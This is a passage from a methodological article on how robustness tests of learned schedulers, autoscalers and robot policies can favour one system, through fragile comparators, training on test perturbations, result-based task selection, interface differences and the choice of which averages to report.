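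Decima was harder to check because its original paper reports a 21% improvement over tuned hand-written rules on a real 25-machine cluster, but the released code contains only a simulator and simpler comparators. Khilji and colleagues trained Decima for the full 10,000 rounds and measured a 3.0% improvement over the processor-sharing rule. This result doesn't refute the 21% figure, since the comparators and equipment were different. Khilji and colleagues kept Decima in the test as a "narrowed comparison".

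Each cell then had 30 paired runs. To get a p-value, Khilji and colleagues reversed the signs of randomly chosen paired differences 100,000 times and counted how often the resulting average was as extreme as the observed average. They applied the Holm correction across the nine predictions.

### Nine outcomes

In the table, a positive lead means the learned controller did better. Leads are measured in slowdown for DeepRM, cost for Rossi's autoscaler and completion time for Decima. The fourth column, calculated from the published figures, is the lead under perturbation minus the lead without it, which was +24.5 for DeepRM and −85.8 for Rossi's autoscaler.

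| System | Perturbation | Lead at the anchor (95% interval) | Change from undisturbed lead | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRM | Lag, 10 | +195.7 (185.1 to 205.9) | +171.2 | Failed |
| DeepRM | Heavy tail, α = 1.5 | +91.8 (79.9 to 104.6) | +67.3 | Failed |
| DeepRM | Attack, ε = 0.05 | +23.6 (21.7 to 25.4) | −0.9 | Failed |
| Rossi | Lag, 10 s | +965.1 (943.1 to 986.5) | +1,050.9 | Failed |
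| Rossi | Heavy tail, α = 1.5 | −106.0 (−113.1 to −98.7) | −20.2 | Confirmed |
| Rossi | Attack, ε = 0.05 | −91.0 (−95.4 to −86.8) | −5.2 | Confirmed |
| Decima | Lag, λ = 1.0 | +716,396 (653,206 to 779,842) | – | Failed |
| Decima | Heavy tail, w = 0.5 | +8,044 (1,138 to 16,525) | – | Failed |
| Decima | Attack, ε = 0.05 | +2,001 (1,057 to 3,019) | – | Failed |

The two confirmations are weaker evidence than they appear. A prediction counted as confirmed if the learned controller was behind at the anchor. Rossi's autoscaler had already lost to the threshold rule in all 30 undisturbed runs, so even a perturbation with no effect could have confirmed the prediction. DeepRM's prediction, by contrast, would have failed even if DeepRM had lost most of its 24.5-point lead. Since the predictions were about degradation, it would have been better to register the change from the undisturbed lead.

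Decima's result under the heavy tail is the weakest of the seven failures. It did better than the comparator in only 16 of 30 runs, with a median difference near zero, and a few large wins produced the positive average. The corrected p-value of 0.033 comes from a one-sided test in whichever direction the result had gone, which doubles the chance of a false positive. Khilji and colleagues report that a two-sided test gives about 0.066. The prediction that Decima would fall behind still has no support, but the data don't show that Decima is better either.

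### How a better comparator removed most of Rossi's lead

Rossi's autoscaler had its largest lead, 965 units, under lag. The threshold rule performed very poorly in that cell because its measurements were ten seconds old. It kept adding containers after the load had eased and kept removing them after the load had returned. The number of containers swung between the smallest and largest permitted, and the load repeatedly reached about three times what the running containers could handle.

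Khilji and colleagues suspected that a controller in real use would not behave like this, so they built one to the specification of the autoscaler in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers. The autoscaler multiplies the number of containers by the ratio of actual to target utilisation. With a target of 50%, four containers running at 75% give 4 × 75/50 = 6. It ignores deviations within 10% of the target, adds containers at once, and waits five minutes before removing any. They checked that their version matched the specification before running it under any perturbation.

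| Condition | Rossi's lead over the threshold rule | Rossi's lead over the Kubernetes-style controller |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | −85.8 | −31.6 |
| Lag, 10 s | +965.1 | +23.0 |
| Heavy tail | −106.0 | −52.4 |
| Attack | −91.0 | −36.8 |

Under lag, the lead of Rossi's autoscaler fell from 965 cost units to 23. It still had a lower cost in all 30 runs, so the direction of the verdict did not change.

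The threshold rule was the stronger comparator in all three conditions without lag, where its cost was about 54 units lower than the Kubernetes-style controller's. A tester who chose the comparator with the better undisturbed score would therefore have picked the threshold rule and reported the 965-unit lead.

Rossi's 23-unit lead also depends on how an operator configures the Kubernetes-style controller. Khilji and colleagues tried eight configurations, combining four utilisation targets with a waiting period of five minutes or none. Under lag, Rossi's autoscaler kept its lead in three of them, by 62, 23 and 12 units, and lost in the other five. No configuration's performance fell nearly as far as the threshold rule's. Khilji and colleagues attribute this stability partly to the five-minute wait, but the wait can't be essential, because at a 40% target the controller did better without it,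 reducing Rossi's lead from 62 units to 12. The controller's proportional rule and 10% tolerance are more likely explanations.

In the undisturbed runs, Rossi's autoscaler made about 1,500 reconfigurations per run, while the threshold rule made 56. This difference barely affects the cost score, which gives reconfigurations a weight of only 0.01. In a recalculation from the released records, raising that weight to 0.30 increased the threshold rule's advantage from 99 cost units to 487 but changed no verdict. The difference would still matter to an operator for whom every reconfiguration risks an interruption.

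### Learning during the test

The result under lag also depended on whether Rossi's autoscaler could keep learning. Khilji and colleagues ran a second version from a frozen checkpoint, with learning switched off. At a lag of 10 seconds, this version lost to the threshold rule by 233.7 units, which would have confirmed the prediction.

They rejected the frozen version because it failed the reproduction gate. Without any perturbation, its cost was 608.9, about three times the 204.1 of the version that keeps learning. Their reason for the change doesn't depend on the frozen sweep's verdict, since the published controller learns as it runs and the frozen one already performed badly without perturbation. This matters because they call the frozen sweep "superseded", which suggests that they ran it first, and changing a test after seeing its verdict is normally suspicious.

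The reversal still matters to an operator who would not let a controller keep learning on a live system, because the frozen version is closer to what that operator would run. That version performed badly both with and without lag. A frozen test plan should therefore state which checkpoint each controller starts from and whether it may learn between the first run and the last.

### What happens when a decision is out of date

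Under the registered stale-action rule for DeepRM's test, a scheduler did nothing when it chose a job that was no longer waiting or no longer fitted. Tetris\* wasted 68.6% of its lagged steps this way, and its slowdown kept growing as the lag increased.

Khilji and colleagues then tried a different rule, called first fit, which responds to an invalid choice by starting the first waiting job that fits. DeepRM's lead at the anchor fell by about 63%, from 195.7 to roughly 72, which is still about three times its undisturbed lead. DeepRM remained ahead at every lag they tested.

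Both rules are defensible. The registered rule, doing nothing after an invalid choice, resembles the original DeepRM simulator, where the clock also moves on. It may exaggerate the harm, because a real cluster would probably reject the request at once and let the scheduler try again. But first fit helps the scheduler by picking a replacement job from the current queue, so some of the improvement comes from the fallback and not from Tetris\*. The direction of the result is fairly secure, but neither figure is a good estimate of how far ahead DeepRM would be in practice.

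### Decima at two lags

Decima's lead under lag depended on the magnitude of the lag. At the anchor, λ = 1.0, Decima beat the processor-sharing rule in all 30 runs, by 24% to 40%. The plan also called for testing each perturbation at several magnitudes, and at λ = 0.25 the processor-sharing rule did better in 24 of the 30 runs. Its lead was 13,305 units of completion time (interval 6,168 to 19,833; corrected p = 0.003).

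A tester with an anchor of 0.25 would have reported the prediction as correct. The reversal is much smaller than Decima's lead of 716,396 units at λ = 1.0, but it may matter more to an operator whose measurements are usually only slightly late, since the anchor is at the top of the calibrated range.

The cause of the reversal is unclear. Decima was 3.0% ahead without lag, behind at 0.25 and far ahead at 1.0. Khilji and colleagues checked the code that generates the lags and found no rounding error. But they drew new random lags at each magnitude, so the result at 0.25 depends on the particular lags drawn as well as their magnitude. They therefore make no claim about the shape of the curve. Repeating the test at 0.25 with new draws, and at magnitudes on either side with scaled versions of the same draws, would show whether mild lag hurts Decima more than its comparator.

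Khilji and colleagues also ran Decima against a scheduler that accounts for dependencies between stages and starts with the job that has the least work left. Decima won in all four conditions, by 1.8 million units under lag. This scheduler seems to be a weaker comparator than the processor-sharing rule, although they call it the stronger one. Decima beat it by about 410,000 units under the heavy tail and 150,000 under attack, but beat the processor-sharing rule by only 8,044 and 2,001. If Decima's own times were the same in both sets of runs, this scheduler was slower than the processor-sharing rule in every disturbed condition, and beating it is weak evidence that Decima would beat a scheduler that a company actually uses.

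Results were steadier in the other sweeps. DeepRM stayed ahead at every lag and attack strength in the realistic range. Khilji and colleagues report one run at ε = 0.2, outside that range, as a non-completion. The threshold rule stayed competitive with Rossi's autoscaler at lags of up to 2 seconds and collapsed only at 5 seconds or more, so an anchor of 2 seconds would have missed the collapse.

### An attack that only one side received

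The attack altered the learned controllers' decisions far more than their results. It changed DeepRM's preferred action in 69.8% of the states examined and Rossi's decision in 20.9% of steps. It lowered Decima's probability of choosing its original action from 0.341 to 0.279. Yet DeepRM's average slowdown rose by only about 0.9, and Rossi's cost rose by 5.2.

The attack did not affect the comparators, so each of these increases equals the size of the change in the corresponding lead. This is also why Rossi's autoscaler lost exactly 5.2 units relative to both the threshold rule and the Kubernetes-style controller.

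Attacking only the learned controller is a reasonable way to test whether someone can exploit its neural network or table. It also makes DeepRM's continued lead more impressive, because the test put DeepRM at a disadvantage. But it can't show which controller handles bad telemetry better. That comparison requires giving both controllers the same altered readings. In a real cluster, a faulty monitor would send the same wrong numbers to whichever controller was running, and a threshold rule might react badly to them.

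The losses may be small because many of DeepRM's options are almost equally good, so a changed decision rarely does much harm. Khilji and colleagues tested this explanation by training versions with ten, three or one of the waiting jobs visible. If it were right, the attack should have hurt more with three jobs than with ten, but they detected no increase. The one-job version failed its competence check, so it gave no evidence either way, and the cause remains unknown.

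### What the plan fixed and what later work explained

The registered plan fixed the nine predictions, the anchors, the comparators and the rule for invalid choices. Without it, Khilji and colleagues could have presented first fit as the obvious rule, and nobody would have known how much the rule mattered. They had also promised to report any reversal inside the realistic range, even one that favoured the explanation they argue against, as Decima's loss at λ = 0.25 did.

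But the plan also fixed the fragile comparator. On the registered results alone, Rossi's autoscaler would have appeared to win by 965 units with a tiny p-value. Only later diagnosis revealed the oscillation, the wasted steps of Tetris\* and the gap between Decima's published claim and its released code. That diagnosis allowed more freedom of choice than the registered tests, and running eight configurations of the Kubernetes-style controller was a good way to limit that freedom.

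At least part of the sweep was probably registered after the first results, because its plan included an alarm for large differences between Rossi's autoscaler and the Kubernetes-style controller. Khilji and colleagues had built that controller to investigate the original lag result. Readers therefore need a separate date for each stage.

Khilji and colleagues put the plan, the perturbation specifications, the controllers and the evaluation scripts in a public GitHub repository. Anyone can check the wording of the plan against the results, but commit dates alone would not prove that the plan came first. The seven failed predictions don't prove it either, because they were based on the explanation that Khilji and colleagues dispute, and their failure supported the paper's argument.

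### How far the results reach

The test covers three systems, two of which share authors. Khilji and colleagues chose each as the most influential of its kind, so the results provide little evidence about newer or less famous systems. The 30 runs of Rossi's autoscaler were not fully independent, because they came from successive stretches of one long simulation. A registered check that resampled blocks of 5 or 10 neighbouring runs didn't change whether any interval included zero. The matching significance test was useless with blocks of 10, because three blocks allow only eight combinations of signs, which keeps the p-value at 1/8 or above.

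All the tests ran in simulators, which omit programs competing for the same hardware, very short bursts of traffic and irregular timing. Khilji and colleagues reply that a comparison between two controllers on the same simulated workload holds whatever the simulator omits. This is true for that workload, but the ranking could differ in a real cluster if an omitted effect harms one controller more than the other. Such an effect can be large, since ten seconds of delay in their own lag test turned an 85.8-unit deficit into a 965-unit lead.

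They also blame publishing incentives, which they think reward gains over convenient comparators. The tests are consistent with this but can't establish it, because they measure controllers, not researchers' motives. *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines* (2026), another preprint from June, supports the narrower technical point. It identifies baseline calibration, reward design and realistic evaluation as the bottleneck in learned resource control, rather than the choice of algorithm.

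In 2016, Mao and colleagues called their evaluation of DeepRM preliminary and noted that hand-written rules are often easier to explain, verify and introduce gradually. For those reasons, an operator might prefer a hand-written rule even if a learned scheduler such as DeepRM performed best in every cell.

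## How a test comes to favour one system

A frozen, dated plan stops a tester from choosing the winner afterwards, but the plan can still favour one system. In the scheduler test, the advantage came from a fragile comparator. It can also come from the training data, the selection of test cases, the robot's cameras and command format, or the choice of results to report. The tester need not intend to deceive anyone, and often has a sensible, unrelated reason for the decision that creates the advantage.

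### Training on the test's own perturbations

Publishing a frozen test lets other people check it, but it also gives them the perturbation code, which they can use to generate training data. A developer who wants a policy to cope with moved cameras has good reason to train on that data. As more developers do this, the benchmark's scores become a worse measure of how policies handle unfamiliar conditions. A developer can also fit a policy to the test without training on it, by building ten versions and publishing the one with the highest benchmark score.

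Fei and colleagues built a training set for LIBERO-Plus by replaying LIBERO's recorded actions in altered scenes and keeping the attempts that still succeeded, more than 20,000 of them. To avoid overlap with the test, they used different textures and noise settings, and camera angles 5 degrees away from the test's. Further training on these examples raised OpenVLA-OFT's success under camera changes from 55.6% to 92.8%. The 5-degree gap rules out exact copies of the test views, but most test views are probably still close to views in the training set.

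The training set contained no changes to the arm's starting pose. When the test changed that pose, success rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%, which was below the 31.9% reached by a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on each suite separately, without any of the new data.

Cui and colleagues later tested the further-trained policy, which they call OFT-Plus, on LIBERO-RIG. The table gives success rates averaged over all five levels.

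| Perturbation | OpenVLA-OFT | OFT-Plus | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 0.590 | 0.787 | +0.197 |
| Camera orientation | 0.701 | 0.867 | +0.166 |
| Camera field of view | 0.874 | 0.922 | +0.048 |
| Robot base | 0.589 | 0.608 | +0.019 |
| Wrist-camera mount | 0.730 | 0.723 | −0.007 |
| Control rate | 0.661 | 0.653 | −0.008 |
| Rotation of commands | 0.673 | 0.663 | −0.010 |
| Table height | 0.803 | 0.785 | −0.018 |
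| Gain, pose noise, gripper pads | – | – | at most 0.004 |

OFT-Plus has learned something about cameras, since its advantage carries over to camera positions that another team chose. But over the eight perturbations that don't alter the scene camera, OFT-Plus averages 0.773 and the original 0.775. Cui and colleagues write that the two policies differ by no more than 0.02 on everything except camera position and orientation, but their figures show a difference of 0.048 for field of view. Some benefit there is unsurprising, because changing the field of view alters the same images that the extra training varied.

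The extra training helps a buyer whose cameras get knocked, but it makes the LIBERO-Plus score a misleading measure of general robustness. OFT-Plus beats the ordinary OpenVLA-OFT by 9.9 points on LIBERO-Plus overall, but by only 3.5 on LIBERO-RIG.

The same problem can arise in image recognition, where ImageNet-C tests programs on images with graded corruptions such as noise and blur. Developers often make such programs more robust through augmentation, which means training them on deliberately altered images. If the alterations resemble the test's corruptions, part of the score reflects that resemblance.

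Testing on perturbation families absent from training shows how far a system's gains extend. In *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations*, Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a module that cleans up each camera image before the controller receives it. They trained it on the same seven operators used in the main test, including rain, haze and motion blur. In that test, the module raised a controller's average return from 562 to 730, or 95% of the 769 it earned with clean images. On six perturbation families that the module had not trained on, the controller earned between 70% and 97% of its clean-image return. The module had clearly learned more than the seven operators, but a score based on those seven alone would have overstated its performance on at least one of the new families.

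The line between trained and held-out perturbations isn't always clear. Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, trained language models to choose the right software tool for a user's request. Their training data presented the same decision in several formats and with the tools renamed. They tested nine perturbations and reported separately on the two they considered similar to the training changes (89.6% correct) and the seven they considered different (86.9%). Reporting the groups separately is good practice, and the small gap is encouraging, but one of the seven replaces tool names with aliases, which is close to the renaming used in training.

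A tester should hold out whole families of perturbations, grouped by what they change, and not just new magnitudes of familiar perturbations. Secret tests offer stronger protection but are less open. A public benchmark can add a new family from time to time and report each policy's score on it separately, alongside a list of the perturbations in that policy's training data.

### Choosing test cases by model results

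When several policies succeed almost every time, a benchmark designer may want to remove the easy cases. Fei and colleagues generated 14,000 perturbed tasks, ran several widely used policies on them, and removed the tasks that all or most of the policies solved. After balancing the types of perturbation, they had 10,030 tasks.

They then sorted these into five difficulty levels by counting how many of four policies (OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0-fast and UniVLA) solved each task. All four solved every level-1 task, exactly three solved each level-2 task, and so on up to level 5, where none did. All four policies also appear in the published comparison.

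The levels therefore measure how these four policies performed, not how large the perturbation was. On the runs used to set the levels, the four policies' average success must be 100% at level 1, then 75%, 50%, 25% and 0%. Fei and colleagues plot success against level, but such a plot would show this average decline for these policies however robust or fragile they were.

Comparisons with a new policy are harder to interpret. Suppose five equally good policies each solve 70% of the candidate tasks, independently of one another, and the results of four of them are used to set the difficulty levels. The fifth will solve about 70% of tasks at every level, so it appears to beat the others by 70 points at level 5, where they all fail, and to lose by 30 at level 1, where they all succeed. If the designer also removes the 24% of tasks that all four solved, their success rate on the rest falls to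 61%. The fifth policy's rate stays at 70%, so it leads by 9 points even though it is no better.

Real policies tend to fail on the same tasks, so the bias should be smaller in practice. It would disappear if exactly the same tasks were hard for all five. Running the four policies again on the final benchmark would remove the bias due to luck, but not the bias due to weaknesses the fifth doesn't share.

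Selecting tasks can change a ranking. In the published results for lighting changes, a version of OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera scored 68.2% on the candidate tasks, behind π0-fast at 73.0%. On the final tasks it scored 76.8%, ahead of π0-fast at 73.2%. Removing easy tasks would normally lower both scores, but both rose, so balancing the lighting types probably caused the reversal.

Researchers who test language models had already met this problem. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied adversarial filtering, which uses a model to remove easy test questions. They trained many simple classifiers on one model's internal representation of the questions, removed the questions that most classifiers answered correctly, and repeated the process. They used each of 18 models in turn to filter four sets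 of questions, then tested separately trained copies of all 18 on the filtered sets.

The filtered tests were harder for nearly all the models, as intended. On one set, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored more than 45%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing.

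The ranking of the models depended on which one was used to filter the test. Chance explains some of this, because scores on the hardest tests were so close that a few questions could move a model several places. It does not explain why models did particularly badly on tests they had been used to filter, where nearly all of them fell several places and none rose. Phang and colleagues found signs of the same penalty in tests that people had written to defeat a particular model, though they had few such tests to examine.

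Filtering also kept more of the questions on which human annotators disagreed. Some of these may be difficult, but others may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer recorded. A robot benchmark runs a similar risk with impossible tasks. A task that no policy solves goes into level 5, whether the robot needs more skill or the bowl is out of reach.

Phang and colleagues suggest combining several filter models, which might spread the penalty more evenly but would not remove the disputed questions. They also advise against measuring a test's difficulty with the model that filtered it. Someone testing robots can avoid most of these problems by setting levels in physical units, as Cui and colleagues do, or by grading tasks with policies that aren't in the comparison. Publishing results for the unfiltered tasks as well lets readers see what the selection changed.

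### Keeping only the cases that one system solved

The choice of test layouts can also depend on a single system's results. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra to control simulated robot arms directly, without a trained robot policy. On a task that requires picking up a named object, the model succeeded in 42 of 50 layouts. For their perturbation tests, they chose eight layouts that the model had solved and ran one episode per layout under each condition.

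| Condition | Successes out of 8 |
|---|---|
| No perturbation | 8 |
| Images upside down | 8 |
| Images mirrored left to right | 6 |
| No head camera | 6 |
| Only the right wrist camera | 3 |
| Random shift added to each movement, 10 cm on average | 3 |
| Signs of all position coordinates reversed | 4 |

The test included only layouts that GPT-6 Astra had solved, so the system's undisturbed result had to be 8 out of 8. Zhang and colleagues point out that this count could only fall. The test contained no failures that a perturbation could turn into successes.

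Some of the fall may also be luck. If all 50 layouts were equally hard and GPT-6 Astra had an 84% chance of solving each one on any attempt, rerunning the eight chosen layouts with no perturbation would give 6.7 successes on average, and six or fewer about 37% of the time. The two results of six are therefore weak evidence of harm. The results of three are much stronger evidence, because three or fewer would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Some layouts are probably harder than others, in which case luck explains less of the fall than this calculation implies.

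Another experiment in the same study shows how large the distortion can be. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on 340 matched cases, with and without a worked example of the task that included images. It solved 78 cases (22.9%) without the example and 61 (17.9%) with it. The example turned 48 successes into failures and 31 failures into successes. If the researchers had kept only the 78 cases solved without the example, the success rate would have appeared to fall from 100% to 38%.

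In a comparison, the direction of this bias depends on what the tester measures. If a second controller were tested on the same eight layouts, GPT-6 Astra would have an advantage in undisturbed success, because Zhang and colleagues chose layouts it could solve. But it would be at a disadvantage if the tester compared how much each controller's success rate fell under perturbation, because it could drop further from a perfect score. Zhang and colleagues made no such comparison. They wanted to see whether the model would correct its movements during an episode, and starting with layouts it could solve was reasonable for that purpose.

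A tester who needs solvable cases can choose them with another controller. If that isn't possible, the tester can get a fairer baseline by rerunning the undisturbed episodes with new random draws after the selection.

### Cameras and command formats

The same perturbation can affect two policies differently because of how they connect to the robot. When Cui and colleagues rotated the direction of commands, the score of X-VLA, which sends absolute target poses, fell from 0.976 to 0.968. The score of OpenVLA-OFT, which sends small displacements, fell from 0.966 to 0.673.

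An absolute target may let the robot keep correcting the remaining error. Suppose the target is 10 cm away and a fault rotates every movement by 25 degrees. The first movement ends 4.3 cm from the target. If the controller aims at the same target again, the second movement ends 1.9 cm away and the third 0.8 cm. A policy that plans several displacements at once has no fixed target to return to, so its errors can add up until it receives the next image.

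This is a real merit if the robot will run with the same command format and the simulated fault behaves like the real one. The simulated fault has to leave the target in the right place. If a real calibration error also rotated the target by 10 degrees around the robot's base, a target 50 cm from the base would move by 8.7 cm, and the hand would accurately reach the wrong place.

However, a researcher can't credit this result to X-VLA's training alone, because its command format may also explain it. Separating the two explanations would require training the same policy with both command formats. X-VLA's design also doesn't protect it from every fault. When the table height changed, its success rate was 0.555, the lowest of the eight policies.

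A policy's cameras can also affect which tests favour it. The version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera did much worse than the version with one when the scene camera moved, and it also did worse when the lighting changed, at 68.2% compared with 85.8%. When Fei and colleagues replaced the scene camera's images with black frames, three policies with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43.0% to 67.3% of episodes. But the version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera did better when the arm started in an unusual pose, at 43.7% compared with 37.2%.

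When a test moves only the scene camera, a policy that also uses a wrist camera can score well by relying on the view that stayed the same. Its high score therefore doesn't show that it has learned to interpret unfamiliar views. The wrist camera is still worth paying for if it keeps a workshop owner's robot working after someone knocks the scene camera's tripod. But if the wrist camera can slip too, the owner also needs to test that fault, and there a policy that doesn't use a wrist camera has the advantage.

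A controller's interface can also reveal information about the perturbation. When Zhang and colleagues reversed the signs of the position coordinates, the limits in the instructions for moving the arm were reversed too. The permitted height went from between 0.7 and 1.565 metres to between −1.565 and −0.7 metres, a strong hint that the signs had changed. After each movement, GPT-6 Astra also received a message with the distance between the hand and the requested position. Its output in one episode with random shifts mentioned a miss of 129 mm. Many robot policies would have to infer such an error from the images. The message is a fair advantage if the deployed robot will provide it, but the reversed limits are probably an accident of the test.

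To separate these effects, a tester should apply each fault where it would physically occur, so that it reaches every system as it would in use. A researcher comparing training methods can also blank out every wrist camera, but a buyer should leave them on.

### Reporting one level or one average

A tester can run a balanced set of perturbations and still favour one system in the report. Chen and Yuille defined three levels for each of their nine perturbations. One perturbation gives the model three irrelevant tools to ignore at level 1, five at level 2 and eight at level 3, where some have names similar to the correct tool's. In another, level 3 replaces the tools' names with codes such as "tool_17", so the model has to rely on their descriptions.

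With six subsets of questions, this gave 9 × 3 × 6 = 162 files of test cases. The main perturbation score is the average over the 54 files at level 2, which Chen and Yuille describe as representative of medium difficulty. They publish no results for level 1 or level 3, so readers can't check whether level 2 is representative, or whether the training methods rank the same at level 3. The middle level is a natural choice, and running one level instead of three saves computing time. There is no sign that they chose it because it suited their method.

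Their level-2 results also leave the size of the improvement uncertain. In the main table, the smallest model scored 85.5% when trained with their full method and 81.1% with a simpler method that imitates expert decisions shown in varied formats. An appendix gives separate level-2 results for each perturbation, which average 87.5% for the full method and 61.3% for the simpler one. The full method therefore leads by about 4 points in one table and 26 in the other, although both use the same model and level and report averages over three training runs. Chen and Yuille don't explain the difference.

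An average can hide as much as a result at a single level. The table splits the LIBERO-RIG results into two groups, using the published rates for five of the eight policies.

| Policy | Three scene-camera perturbations | Other eight perturbations | All eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 0.846 | 0.846 | 0.846 |
| OFT-Plus | 0.859 | 0.773 | 0.796 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.722 | 0.775 | 0.761 |
| π0 | 0.683 | 0.779 | 0.752 |
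| X-VLA | 0.427 | 0.816 | 0.710 |

Of the eight policies, OFT-Plus ranks first on the scene-camera perturbations and sixth on the others, while X-VLA ranks sixth and second.

The way perturbations are grouped can change a system's average even if none are left out. Cui and colleagues count the scene camera's position, orientation and field of view as three perturbations, which gives that camera 3/11 of the total weight. Counting them as one would raise X-VLA's average from 0.710 to 0.773 and move it from sixth place to fourth. Either grouping is defensible, so the designer should choose one before seeing results and publish the score for each perturbation.

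Zhang and colleagues' main result, a comparison without added perturbations, also depends on how the scores are averaged. They tested GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks in five categories, and it ranked above all 40 publicly listed robot policies. Its average success rate was 22.5%, compared with 19.3% for the best of those policies, DM0.5. On open-ended tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 31.0% of episodes and DM0.5 in 2.1%. Without that category, DM0.5 would lead by 23.7% to 20.4%. Zhang and colleagues took the categories and their weights from the benchmark rather than choosing them to suit GPT-6 Astra, and they report the uneven results prominently. A buyer who needs precise assembly should still prefer DM0.5, which scored 16.8% on precision tasks, compared with 4.0% for GPT-6 Astra.

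### Checking a published test

Readers can look for most of these problems in the paper and its appendices, without running code. A problem usually narrows a claim instead of refuting it. For example, "more robust" may become "more robust to moved scene cameras".

Several of the checks below draw on *LoopQ* (Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin, 2026), which tested ways to compress robot policies by storing their numbers with fewer bits. Each compressed policy and its uncompressed original ran on the same perturbed LIBERO-Plus tasks.

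- Compare the training data with the list of perturbations. If they overlap, look for separate scores on families that were absent from training. If there are none, treat the result as evidence about the trained perturbations only.
- Find out how the test cases were chosen. If model results decided which cases to keep or how to grade them, see whether those models also appear in the comparison. A perfect undisturbed score can be a sign that someone kept only solved cases.
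- Check that both systems faced the same cases. Bukhari and colleagues used 72 tasks per combination of perturbation type and suite for some policies, and half of LIBERO-Plus for others. They warn that absolute scores are therefore comparable only between a compressed policy and its original.
- See who ran the comparator. The developers of a compression method called QVLA reported 96.7% success for it on LIBERO and 92.5% for AWQ, a general-purpose rival. When Bukhari and colleagues ran AWQ themselves, compressing the same parts of the policy, it reached 96.6%.
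- List each system's cameras, command format and extra information, and ask whether the perturbation reaches all of them. A score that doesn't change at all may mean that the policy never used the altered input.
- Multiply out the operators, levels and task groups in the methods section, and compare the total with the results. Missing combinations may be harmless, but the paper should account for them.
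- Recalculate the headline average from the detailed tables, then leave out one category at a time. If the winner changes, the category scores are more informative than the average.
- Look for crashed episodes. In one of Bukhari and colleagues' runs, AWQ succeeded in 97.7% of the 432 episodes that finished, but in 84.4% of all 500 when crashes counted as failures.
- Check whether the test could have detected a loss that matters. With 50 episodes in each of LIBERO's four suites, Bukhari and colleagues put the margin of error on the average at 4.7 points. Some compressed policies with no significant loss on ordinary LIBERO lost 1.5 to 4.3 points on the perturbed tasks, so a small test could easily have missed the difference.
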